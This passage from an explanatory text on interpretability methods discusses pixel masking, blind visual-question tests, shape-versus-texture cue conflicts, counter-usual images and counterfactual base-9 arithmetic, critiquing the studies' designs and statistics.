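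To study one particular model, researchers therefore have to hide parts of the input without retraining, and choose carefully what replaces them. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes pictures of objects on three different backgrounds: black, white, and random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. A result that appears with all three is less likely to come from the model's reaction to one of them. In tables of data, Hameed and colleagues replaced a value with the column's median, a value from a randomly chosen record, or the most distant value possible. In columns of categories, they made sure the replacement was a real category. Researchers face the same choice when they replace activations (see "Removing parts of the trained network").

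### Five per cent of the pixels

Hiding can also be a search for the smallest part of a picture that a network needs. Carter and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Each has 32 × 32 pixels. They masked every pixel in turn, permanently removed the one whose loss lowered the network's confidence in its own answer the least, and repeated this until only 5% of the picture was left, about 51 pixels. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of one network design:

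| Pictures in the test | Trained on full pictures | Trained on pictures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 95.17 | 95.17 |
| Selected 5% of pixels | 94.76 | 94.96 |
| Random 5% of pixels | 10.08 | 51.27 |

Four people who looked at the selected pixels recognised only 19.2% of the pictures on average. Carter and colleagues call it **overinterpretation** when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to a person. They also found it on ImageNet, where a network needed on average about 9% of a picture to be at least 90% confident. For a photograph of a pizza, the pixels it needed were mostly on the table and the edge of the plate.

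These results show that the selected pixels are sufficient when everything else is masked, but not how much the network uses the rest of an intact picture. The search selected pixels that preserved the network's answer, so it was bound to favour ones that this particular network responds to strongly. Another network of the same design, trained from different starting weights, got only 25.8% right on pixels that the first had classified with 94.8% accuracy.

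Carter and colleagues take the success of the newly trained networks as proof that the selected pixels carry real patterns in the dataset. That may be partly true. But the search used the whole picture and the first network's answer, even for the test pictures, so the choice of pixels could itself reveal the answer. A new network might learn to infer it from which pixels were kept. Random pixels avoid this problem, so the 51.27% is a better estimate of how well a network can classify pictures from 5% of their pixels alone. Without retraining, accuracy on the random pixels was 10.08%, which is at the level of guessing. This is another case where a network that wasn't retrained failed to use information that was still there.

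### Visual questions without the picture

Recent models that accept both text and pictures can often answer questions about a picture they haven't received. In *MMGist* (2026), five such models given only the text averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, models scored 51.47% without the visual material, 21 points below their score on the full questions. Guessing would give 25.92%.

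*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six benchmarks. Without pictures, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. For example, on questions with four options, a model that scores 60% with pictures and 45% without has kept 75% of its accuracy. But guessing would score 25%, so the model kept only 20 of its 35 points above chance, or 57%.

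The wording of the test also matters. In a separate test without pictures, models described details of the missing picture over 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no picture and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. A blind test that tells the model the picture is missing can therefore underestimate what the model gets from the text.

Asadi and colleagues went back to the original procedure of training a new model, this time for a medical benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model on the benchmark's public questions without any X-rays. On the test questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists hadn't been able to learn the benchmark's patterns, so the comparison is a poor measure of skill at reading X-rays. But the result does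 show that many answers can be inferred from the questions without the X-rays.

A blind score can come from general knowledge or from patterns in the benchmark itself. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, and rotate until every question has been tested. On VSI-Bench, which asks about space in videos of rooms, this training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. One pattern the model could learn is that over half of the answers to the counting questions are "2". On MMMU the score hardly moved, from 34.2 to 33.6. But GPT-4o, a much stronger model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures, so its success there probably comes mostly from what it already knew.

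A model can score higher by learning such patterns, without getting better at using the videos. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model further on 10,000 questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without them. They then used simple statistics of the answers to delete the most guessable 54% of the benchmark's questions. On the rest, the trained model scored 48.7 with the videos and 32.0 without, a gap of 16.7 points, compared with 12.4 on the full set. Deleting the same share of questions at random left the gap at 12.4.

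Some newer benchmarks are hard to solve without the pictures. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without the pictures solved 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four of them in all three. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the picture lowered the scores of openly available models by 34 to 61 points on the basic form of each question. Neither test would detect a pattern that a model could learn from the benchmark's own questions. Before training on the benchmark's text, the text-only model that Brown and colleagues used scored 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark already filtered for questions that need the picture, and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Both scores are close to the 25 that guessing would give on MMStar. Training on the text then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

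## Setting two cues against each other

The leopard-print sofa had the outline of a sofa and the surface of a leopard. An input like this, in which two cues that normally agree point to different answers, is called a **cue conflict**. Cue conflicts are rare in ordinary photographs, so researchers make their own.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made over a thousand images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, in which software redraws one picture with the fine patterns of another but keeps its contours. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1%. Its top answer for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%, and no kind of cat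 was among its top three.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was typically a patch of skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was often many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. They used only pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly, because we can't learn anything from a network ignoring a texture in a conflict if it can't recognise that texture by itself. They then made five combinations for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. Their analysis excluded the 80 combinations whose shape and texture came from the same category.

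Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The measure is the **shape bias**:

*shape bias = shape decisions ÷ (shape decisions + texture decisions)*

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match one of the two cues. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people, told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

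Geirhos and colleagues also tried removing the texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on pictures reduced to their edges. As with masked pictures, part of the drop may have come from how unusual the inputs were. Conflict pictures look more like photographs, which reduces this problem.

Either the design of the networks or their training pictures could have caused the low scores. To test this, the researchers redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, so the design doesn't force a network to prefer texture. Networks that can use only small patches of a picture (described in "Building a simpler case") did badly on the stylised pictures, so the redrawing seems to have removed most of the local clues. The retrained network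 scored only 60.18% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.13% for the standard one. Training on both kinds of picture, and then on ordinary ones alone, raised the score to 76.72%.

### Glass animals and scrambled silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on pictures with little or no normal texture. Neither network's top answer was right for any of the 20 glass figurines. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". Both networks also got all 40 outline drawings wrong. "Envelope" was among VGG-19's top five answers for 19 of the drawings, perhaps because an addressed envelope is also white with thin black lines.

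VGG-19 did better on black silhouettes, getting 12 of 40 right and placing the right answer among its top five for 20. A silhouette contains little except shape, so the network must have been using shape in some way. Baker and colleagues suspected that it used short stretches of contour and ignored how they fit together. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel and a violin, and rearranged the parts. The right answer stayed in the network's top five for five of the six, while people who saw the scrambled shapes for one second named only 23% of them. When the researchers instead kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge, VGG-19 failed to recognise the objects, while people had no difficulty.

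They concluded that such networks have some access to local shape but none to global shape. "None" is a strong claim to base on six silhouettes, and scrambling them did make the right answer less probable. It was on average 2.26 times as probable before scrambling. The distinction between local and global shape is still important because it adds a third possibility to "texture" and "shape".

Baker and colleagues' own cue-conflict test gave a much less clear result than the one with the elephant-skinned cat. They filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object, and VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's in 23 cases. Forty coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven 43% of the time. Texture won for 17 of the 20 animals but only 6 of the 20 manufactured objects. Baker and colleagues suggest that a network might learn to give less weight to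 texture for manufactured objects, since a sofa can have any pattern while leopards' coats vary little. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, summarises the test by saying that the networks classified by texture, although that was true only of the animals.

### What a forced choice can hide

Suppose that a network adds up points for each category, and that a cat's shape gives "cat" 3 points while an elephant's skin texture gives "elephant" 4. When an image combines the two, the network always answers "elephant", so its shape bias is 0%. Without the texture, "cat" still has 3 points and no other category has any, so the network answers correctly. A network with a shape bias of 0% could therefore recognise every object by its shape. If the shape were worth 5 points, the shape bias would jump to 100%, although the network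 would respond to texture exactly as before. A conflict shows which cue is stronger when both are present, but not how well the network would do with only one of them.

Another problem is that the score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many shapes or textures a model identifies. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a model has become worse at textures. In the silhouette test by Baker and colleagues, VGG-19's top answer matched the shape in five of 40 pictures, the texture in four and neither in 31, which gives a shape bias of 56%. The formula produces shape and texture percentages even for a model whose final classifying layer has never been trained. *Not Too Generative, Not Too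 Discriminative* (2026) includes such percentages, which vary widely, as one would expect.

The measured shape bias also depends on the list of permitted answers. Kim and colleagues tested a range of ImageNet networks on the original conflict pictures. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories available, the networks identified the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. When the researchers restricted the answers to the categories in the test, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

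The pictures also have problems. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the "textures" contained colours and pieces of contour, and that style transfer also applied them to the background, so they filled more of the picture than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture outside the object, and shape bias rose substantially across the 86 models they tested. For ordinary networks, this raised the score about as much as retraining on stylised pictures had. The networks' low scores were therefore partly due to the amount of texture in the pictures.

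### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with separate tests for each cue. They selected 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges.
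- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives each accuracy score as a percentage of the corresponding normal accuracy.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
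| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT, a transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 79.5% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 27.6% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues therefore conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mostly on local shape. The 6 × 6 grid used to disrupt local shape has squares about 37 pixels wide, which are large enough to leave a good deal of fur or skin intact, so texture alone was not enough for this network to maintain its accuracy.

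The comparison between the two cues is weaker, because the interventions differed in strength. When the researchers tested nearly the same settings on 800 pictures, shuffling left 18% of the shape information by their measure, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. A filter that removed as much texture as shuffling removed shape might have reduced accuracy far more. They report similar patterns with other filters, but stronger blurring also removes more of the shape. The results also depend on the photographs. A ResNet-50 had classified most of them with great confidence, so they probably contained plenty of cues. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, average accuracy fell to 62% of normal with reduced texture and to 24% with disrupted local shape.

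The disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is smaller than the two titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues also blamed the training pictures rather than the network design, and they contrasted local texture with *global* shape. They counted a crowd of bottles as texture, although it is full of local shapes. Both sets of results, and those of Baker and colleagues, are compatible with the view that older ImageNet networks depend heavily on local detail, including surface patterns and short pieces of contour, so it goes too far to say that these networks see texture and not shape.

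Reliance on each cue also varies with the training data. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on aerial and satellite images, it depended much more on texture. On most of their medical datasets, removing colour substantially reduced performance.

### Newer vision models

CLIP scores within about three percentage points of people on every test in the table. Better training also raised ResNet-50's score on images with disrupted local shape from 27.6% to 61.8%, without changing the model's design. Burgert and colleagues caution that modern training often includes altered images, some of them similar to the ones in their tests, so part of the gain may come from training on similar images.

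Doshi and colleagues developed a harder test of global shape. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Since both pictures contain the same patches, a model has to use the arrangement to tell them apart. It gets credit for a pair only if it recognises both animals. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels recognised 23.61% of the pairs. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on pictures with captions, recognised 77.78%, although its accuracy on ImageNet was slightly lower. The best models, from the SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2 families, scored nearly as well as people. Chapman's description of image classifiers as checking for many simple, shallow patterns fits the older networks better than these models.

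Training on stylised pictures greatly raised shape bias in this study but had little or no effect on the anagram score. It may therefore have made networks less responsive to texture without making them better at recognising whole shapes. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding a network's training with language moves its decisions in cue conflicts from texture towards shape, but this shift could have the same explanation.

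Kim and colleagues avoid conflicts between cues by showing a model pictures that contain only a shape or only a texture. They score the two separately, and the model gets full credit if it ranks the right label first, half if second, a third if third, and so on. On this test, texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with a texture bias of 77% on the original conflict pictures. Three versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available relative of CLIP, all favoured shape significantly, while only one differed significantly from an even split on the original test. But the shapes and textures come from different categories, such as clocks and hourglasses for shape and strawberries and brain coral for texture, which the researchers chose because people and networks could easily recognise them from that cue. The nearly even result for ResNet-50 therefore partly reflects their choice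 of categories.

### Changing one thing in a text

A single cue is easier to change in a text than in a picture. Two texts that differ in one small respect are a **minimal pair**. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses groups of close variants, called **contrast sets**, to examine a model's decision boundary near a particular example. The decision boundary is the point at which a small change switches the model's answer. For example, a film review might say "The plot is thin, but the acting saves it." Changing "but" to "and" and "saves" to "ruins" makes the review negative while leaving nearly every word in place. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises work in much the same way.

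Scoring should take the pairing into account. A model that ignores the changed words gives both reviews the same answer, so it gets one right and its accuracy is 50%. If it gets credit only when both answers in a pair are right, as in the animal anagrams, it scores zero.

Other edits should leave the answer alone. To test whether a model that rates job applications is influenced by the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity, a researcher can change only the name:

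*effect of the name = average of (rating with a name from group A − rating with a name from group B), over the same applications*

Suppose the effect is 2 points out of 100. To judge whether that is large, the researcher also needs to swap names within each group. If that changes ratings by 2 points as well, the model may be reacting to individual names and not to the group. Each group needs many names, because any one name may also be rare, old-fashioned or associated with a social class. The average effect can be zero even when the swap changes every rating, if it raises half of them by 5 points and lowers the other half by 5. If the employer interviews everyone above 70, the number of applicants whom the swap moves across that line is a better measure of the harm than the average.

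### Editing pictures by degrees

Image generators can now make comparable edits to photographs, such as fading a leopard's spots while keeping the leopard. (They can also produce pictures that contradict common knowledge, which "Showing a model what contradicts its expectations" covers.) The researcher chooses how strong the edit is, and that choice can change the conclusion. Suppose a classifier's probability for "leopard" is 97% with full spots, 96% with a quarter of their contrast removed, 94% with half removed, 60% with three quarters removed, and 8% with no spots. A researcher who tested only one edited picture could conclude that spots hardly matter or that they matter enormously, depending on whether it was the half-faded picture or the spotless one. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) changes a property little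 by little and measures how steeply the model's output responds. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* likewise uses three strengths of stylisation, and Burgert and colleagues vary the size of the shuffled squares.

Burgert and colleagues checked whether their filters left other cues intact by measuring how much fine detail and how much edge structure each one preserved. By this measure, the filter they chose kept 80% of the shape. A simple box blur kept only 36%, so a fall in accuracy after box blurring could come from the loss of either cue. But they capped the scores for fine detail at 100%, so we can't tell from the perfect score for shuffled pictures whether the cuts between squares added sharp lines.

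Generated edits need more checking than filters, because a generator asked to remove a leopard's spots may also alter its pose, the lighting or the grass. Subtracting the original picture from the edited one shows which pixels changed. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment can check that the animal is still recognisable, much as Kim and colleagues had 88 people name the objects in their pictures. It also helps to run the photograph through the generator with an instruction to change nothing. If the classifier's answer shifts, traces left by the generator are affecting it, and the researcher should compare the spotless leopard with this regenerated picture instead of the original.

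## Showing a model what contradicts its expectations

A model can answer "four" without counting when asked how many legs the dog in a photograph has. If the dog is an ordinary one, we can't tell whether the answer came from the picture or from what the model learned about dogs in training, since both lead to "four". But if the dog has five legs, counting gives "five" and memory gives "four". A **counter-usual input** is one changed in this way to contradict what is normally true. It creates a cue conflict in which one of the cues is the model's own stored expectation. The blind tests of visual questions showed how well models do without a picture, while a counter-usual picture shows whether a model still answers from memory when the picture contradicts that memory.

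### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Earlier benchmarks of this type often used leading questions that mentioned the usual fact, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording. Vo and colleagues used neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

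They made pictures in seven domains. They used image generators for the animals and logos, and rejected any picture that looked poor or debatable. The animals were 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They drew the pictures for the other domains with code.

The researchers first showed the models 66 unaltered pictures. All five models named the subject and gave the right count every time. This check left out the patterned grids, which have no usual version. The check matters because only a model that knows the Adidas logo has three stripes can be misled by that knowledge. But it doesn't show that the models can count stripes, since they could have given every number from memory.

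The table gives the results for the main test, in percent, averaged over the five models. The last column is the remainder.

| Domain | What is unusual | Right | Expected wrong answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg too many | 2.12 | 94.14 | 3.74 |
| Logos | Wrong number of stripes, circles or points | 6.13 | 92.99 | 0.88 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or missing | 9.25 | 88.92 | 1.83 |
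| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced at the start of a game | 26.25 | 67.92 | 5.83 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or missing | 2.26 | 93.45 | 4.29 |
| Optical illusions | Shapes changed so that the famous answer is wrong | 50.87 | 49.05 | 0.08 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern around it | 22.44 | 43.45 | 34.11 |
| Average | | 17.05 | 75.70 | 7.25 |

### Why the bias rate says more than the error rate

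The fourth column is the **bias rate**:

*bias rate = answers that match the expected wrong answer ÷ all answers*

Suppose two models each count the legs correctly on 20 of 100 five-legged dogs. The first answers "four" for 76 of the other 80. The second answers "three", "four", "six" and "seven" 20 times each. Both have an error rate of 80%, but their bias rates are 76% and 20%. The first model seems to be answering from memory, while the second seems to be bad at counting. The real results for animals look like the first model. The results for grids look more like a mixture, with about a third of the answers neither right nor the number the surrounding pattern suggests.

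The illusion questions, such as whether two circles are the same size, had only one possible wrong answer, so their bias rate is nearly the same as their error rate and adds no information. Half of the illusion pictures were unaltered, and the models answered 78.02% of those correctly, compared with 23.74% of the altered ones. Counting only the altered pictures would lower the overall accuracy from 17% to about 13%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered illusions (65.91%) than on the originals (42.68%), the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on the famous answer.

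### Surroundings and longer reasoning

Vo and colleagues suspected that the models recognised the subject from the rest of the picture and then recalled the usual number. To test this, they masked the background in the photographs and removed or replaced it in the drawings. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 percentage points, to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12%. Accuracy rose only about half as much as bias fell because other mistakes increased from about 7% of answers to 27%. The surroundings encouraged the models to answer from memory, but the models still often miscounted without them.

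Asking the models to be more careful had little effect. Telling them not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70.

Some of the models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. As the reasoning of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 (which was added later) got longer, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. Vo and colleagues conclude that overthinking harms accuracy, but they did not set the length of the reasoning, and the models may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them. Separating the two explanations would require giving a model the same question with different limits on its reasoning.

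The same problem affects their result for tools. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures with code, it did so for only 29.66% of the questions. It got 51.59% of those right, compared with 25.08% overall, but it chose which questions to use the tools on.

### Expectation or poor eyesight

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) object in *CounterCount* that the benchmark's small edits, high counts and geometric shapes make it hard to separate reliance on expectation from ordinary limits of perception. A five-legged dog has only one extra leg, so a model might answer "four" either from memory or because it overlooked a leg. Counting the lines on a Go board with 20 lines instead of 19 is hard regardless of expectation. A model that can't count them might reasonably answer 19, and its bias rate would then be high because of poor perception.

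Further tests by Vo and colleagues support both sides. They gave 78 people a timed version of the animal task. After looking for two seconds, people got 93.75% of the altered animals right, so the extra legs are easy to see. With only a fifth of a second, they got 50% right and gave the usual number of legs 34.44% of the time, so people also fall back on expectation when they can barely see the image. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark the position of each object it counts, got 74.36% of the altered animals right, so the task isn't beyond vision-language models in general.

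Expectation wasn't the only problem for o4-mini, however. The researchers showed it a labelled animal with four legs and another with five, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number. It then mostly stopped giving the usual number, and its bias rate fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% accuracy with the same help, though it may sometimes have guessed "five" from the example and the hint.

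### Giraffes with five heads

Alzahrani and colleagues designed CounterCount to reduce these problems. It has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, from parrots to cottages. For each pair, an image generator made a normal picture and then changed the number of one part while keeping the rest the same. The researchers checked every pair by eye. Most of the counts are small, but many of the changes are large, such as a giraffe with five heads or a spider with four legs. Each question offers four options: the true count, the usual count and two others.

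They tested 16 models, 14 of them openly available, with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of their errors. It would make up 33% if a model chose at random among the three wrong options. When the models had to complete a sentence instead of choosing an option, accuracy on altered pictures was 46.8% and they gave the usual count for 39.3%, so the list of options doesn't explain the effect.

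People scored 98.9% on normal pictures and 97.5% on altered ones. This comparison somewhat favors people, because each answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which cancels out individual slips. They had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew strange pictures might come up.

The effect therefore still appears in the stricter test, although the bias rate is about half the 75.70% in the earlier study. The two studies used different models, pictures and answer formats, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the better design.

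The direction of the change is better evidence that expectation is involved. The bias rate was 64–67% when the generator had removed parts, compared with 22–36% when it had added some. A model that overlooks a leg gives a number that is too low, so overlooking can't explain why a model answers "four" when a cat has three legs.

Errors on high counts remain hard to interpret. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, while on normal pictures it didn't decline with the count. A model can give the right number of legs for an ordinary spider from memory, which hides any difficulty it has in counting to eight. Memory doesn't help with an altered spider, so an error could come from expectation, poor counting or both.

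### Scores for models released in 2026

A high score on normal pictures is a poor guide to how a model handles altered ones. In CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two openly available models from 2026 did better on the altered pictures, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. These scores come from a version of the paper no older than mid-September 2026.

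These scores don't show what the models can do with reasoning switched on. Alzahrani and colleagues switched it on in four openly available models, and accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points. This comparison changes only the reasoning, so it is better evidence than the earlier study's relation between length and accuracy, but it comes from a single run.

The newest models in the paper by Vo and colleagues date from 2025. In tests that year, GPT-5 scored 30.72% on the benchmark and Grok-4 scored 17.71%. GPT-5 got 84.72% of the chess-piece questions right but only 4.76% of those about animals, so its average hides a large improvement on chess pieces. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compares models, lists a score of 83.6% for Seed 2.1 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance. It gives no test date or conditions and cites only "public evals" as its source, so this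 figure needs confirmation. If the figure is right, at least one recent model gets most of these pictures right, though a later model could have learned from the benchmark's pictures, which have been public since 2025, or from similar ones.

### What triggers the expected answer

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what leads the models to recall the usual count. Replacing a word like "parrot" in the question with "animal" made almost no difference, so the models don't seem to need the name. Vo and colleagues had found that naming the subject lowered accuracy by an average of 4.75 points in two models, but most of the drop came from the chess-piece questions, where accuracy fell by 17.53 points. Accuracy on the animal questions, already close to zero, didn't change.

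Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered the bias rate by 4.8. This fits the result from masking backgrounds, since a blurred parrot is harder to recognise. The gain is much smaller than from masking, perhaps because the parrot's legs stay sharp and still show that the animal is a bird. Telling the models that some pictures had been altered, and to count only what they saw, helped about as much as blurring.

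### Following the conflict inside the model

These results show that models often give the usual answer, but they don't show whether information about the extra leg reached the part of the model that produces the answer. A vision-language model typically has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses them to produce text. Vo and colleagues trained probes at several points in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small, openly available model, to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. They did the same with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, for which the model has no usual number. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

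| | Legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The model's own answer | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, although a probe at the last layer could still usually distinguish them from four-legged ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model's memorised knowledge overrides what the encoder has detected.

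The figures for rectangles weaken that conclusion. The model had no expectation about rectangles to override, and the probe was perfect at the last layer, yet the model's own answers were right only 65.52% of the time. This small model is evidently bad at using information about number in general, so expectation may explain only part of its failure with legs. The probe may also have learned to recognise traces of editing rather than legs, because each picture of a five-legged animal was an edited picture of a four-legged one.

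Before intervening, Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention the models gave to the parts in question while answering. These parts received 35.2% more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and 19.6% more for Gemma-3-4B. This is only a correlation, since the parts may be easier to notice in some pictures than in others.

They then increased the attention directly. An attention head computes a raw score for each position and turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Adding log α to the score of a position multiplies its weight by α before the shares are recalculated. For example, if a dog's legs receive 10% of a head's attention and α is 3, their new share is

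*3 × 10 ÷ (3 × 10 + 90) = 25%*

The researchers did this in the 5–10% of heads that already attended most to the relevant parts, and in some versions also blocked attention to the rest of the picture. Accuracy on altered pictures rose in all 14 openly available models, by 3.3 points on average, and the bias rate fell by 4.0 points. The intervention doesn't give the model a new picture, so the model must already have had some of the evidence it needed without using it.

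The gain is small next to the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures. It is also an optimistic estimate, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best result, which they describe as an upper bound. The intervention also relies on a person having marked which parts to count, so the model has less to find on its own. Giving the same boost to randomly chosen regions would show how much of the gain depends on the right location. A more direct test would use activation patching to replace activations recorded on a five-legged dog with those from its four-legged original (see "Erasing or swapping information inside the network").

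## Changing the rules of a familiar task

Models learn habitual ways of doing tasks as well as facts, and researchers can test for these habits by changing one of a task's rules. Suppose a language model answers 27 + 35 correctly. It may have learned how addition works in general, a procedure that works only in base 10, or just the answer to that sum. The correct answer doesn't show which, but testing the model on sums in base 9 can help, because a base-10 procedure or a memorised base-10 answer will usually be wrong there.

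Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call this a **counterfactual task**. They treat a task as a function *f* that depends on an input *x* and on a "world" *w*, which is the set of rules in force:

*right answer = f_w(x)*

The default world has the rules that most text follows, such as counting in tens. The altered world changes one of these rules but keeps the general method the same. If the altered version is no harder, a model that has learned the general method should do about equally well in both worlds, and a drop in performance suggests that the model relies on something tied to the usual rule.

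### A sum in base 9

Base 9 has the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 35:

1. Add the units. Seven and five make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so write 3 and carry 1.
2. Add the nines. Two, three and the carried one make 6.

In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63. Converted to base 10, the two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 3 × 9 + 5 = 32. They add up to 57, which is 6 × 9 + 3, or 63 in base 9. Someone who adds in base 10 out of habit will write 62.

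A sum is useful for this test only if its answer differs between the two bases. For example, 12 + 34 doesn't qualify, because nothing has to be carried and the answer is 46 in both. Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 two-digit sums for each base and made sure that every sum in the altered bases had a different answer in base 10.

### Understanding a rule and applying it

A model that answers 62 may not have understood the instruction to use base 9, or it may have understood but failed to apply it. Wu and colleagues separate these possibilities with a **comprehension check**, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For addition, they asked for the next number after a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9, but a model still counting in base 10 would answer 19. They also asked about numbers ending in 0, to catch models that carried when they shouldn't.

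The table gives the results for the March 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-4. All figures are percentages. "Step by step" means that the prompt asked the model to reason before answering.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
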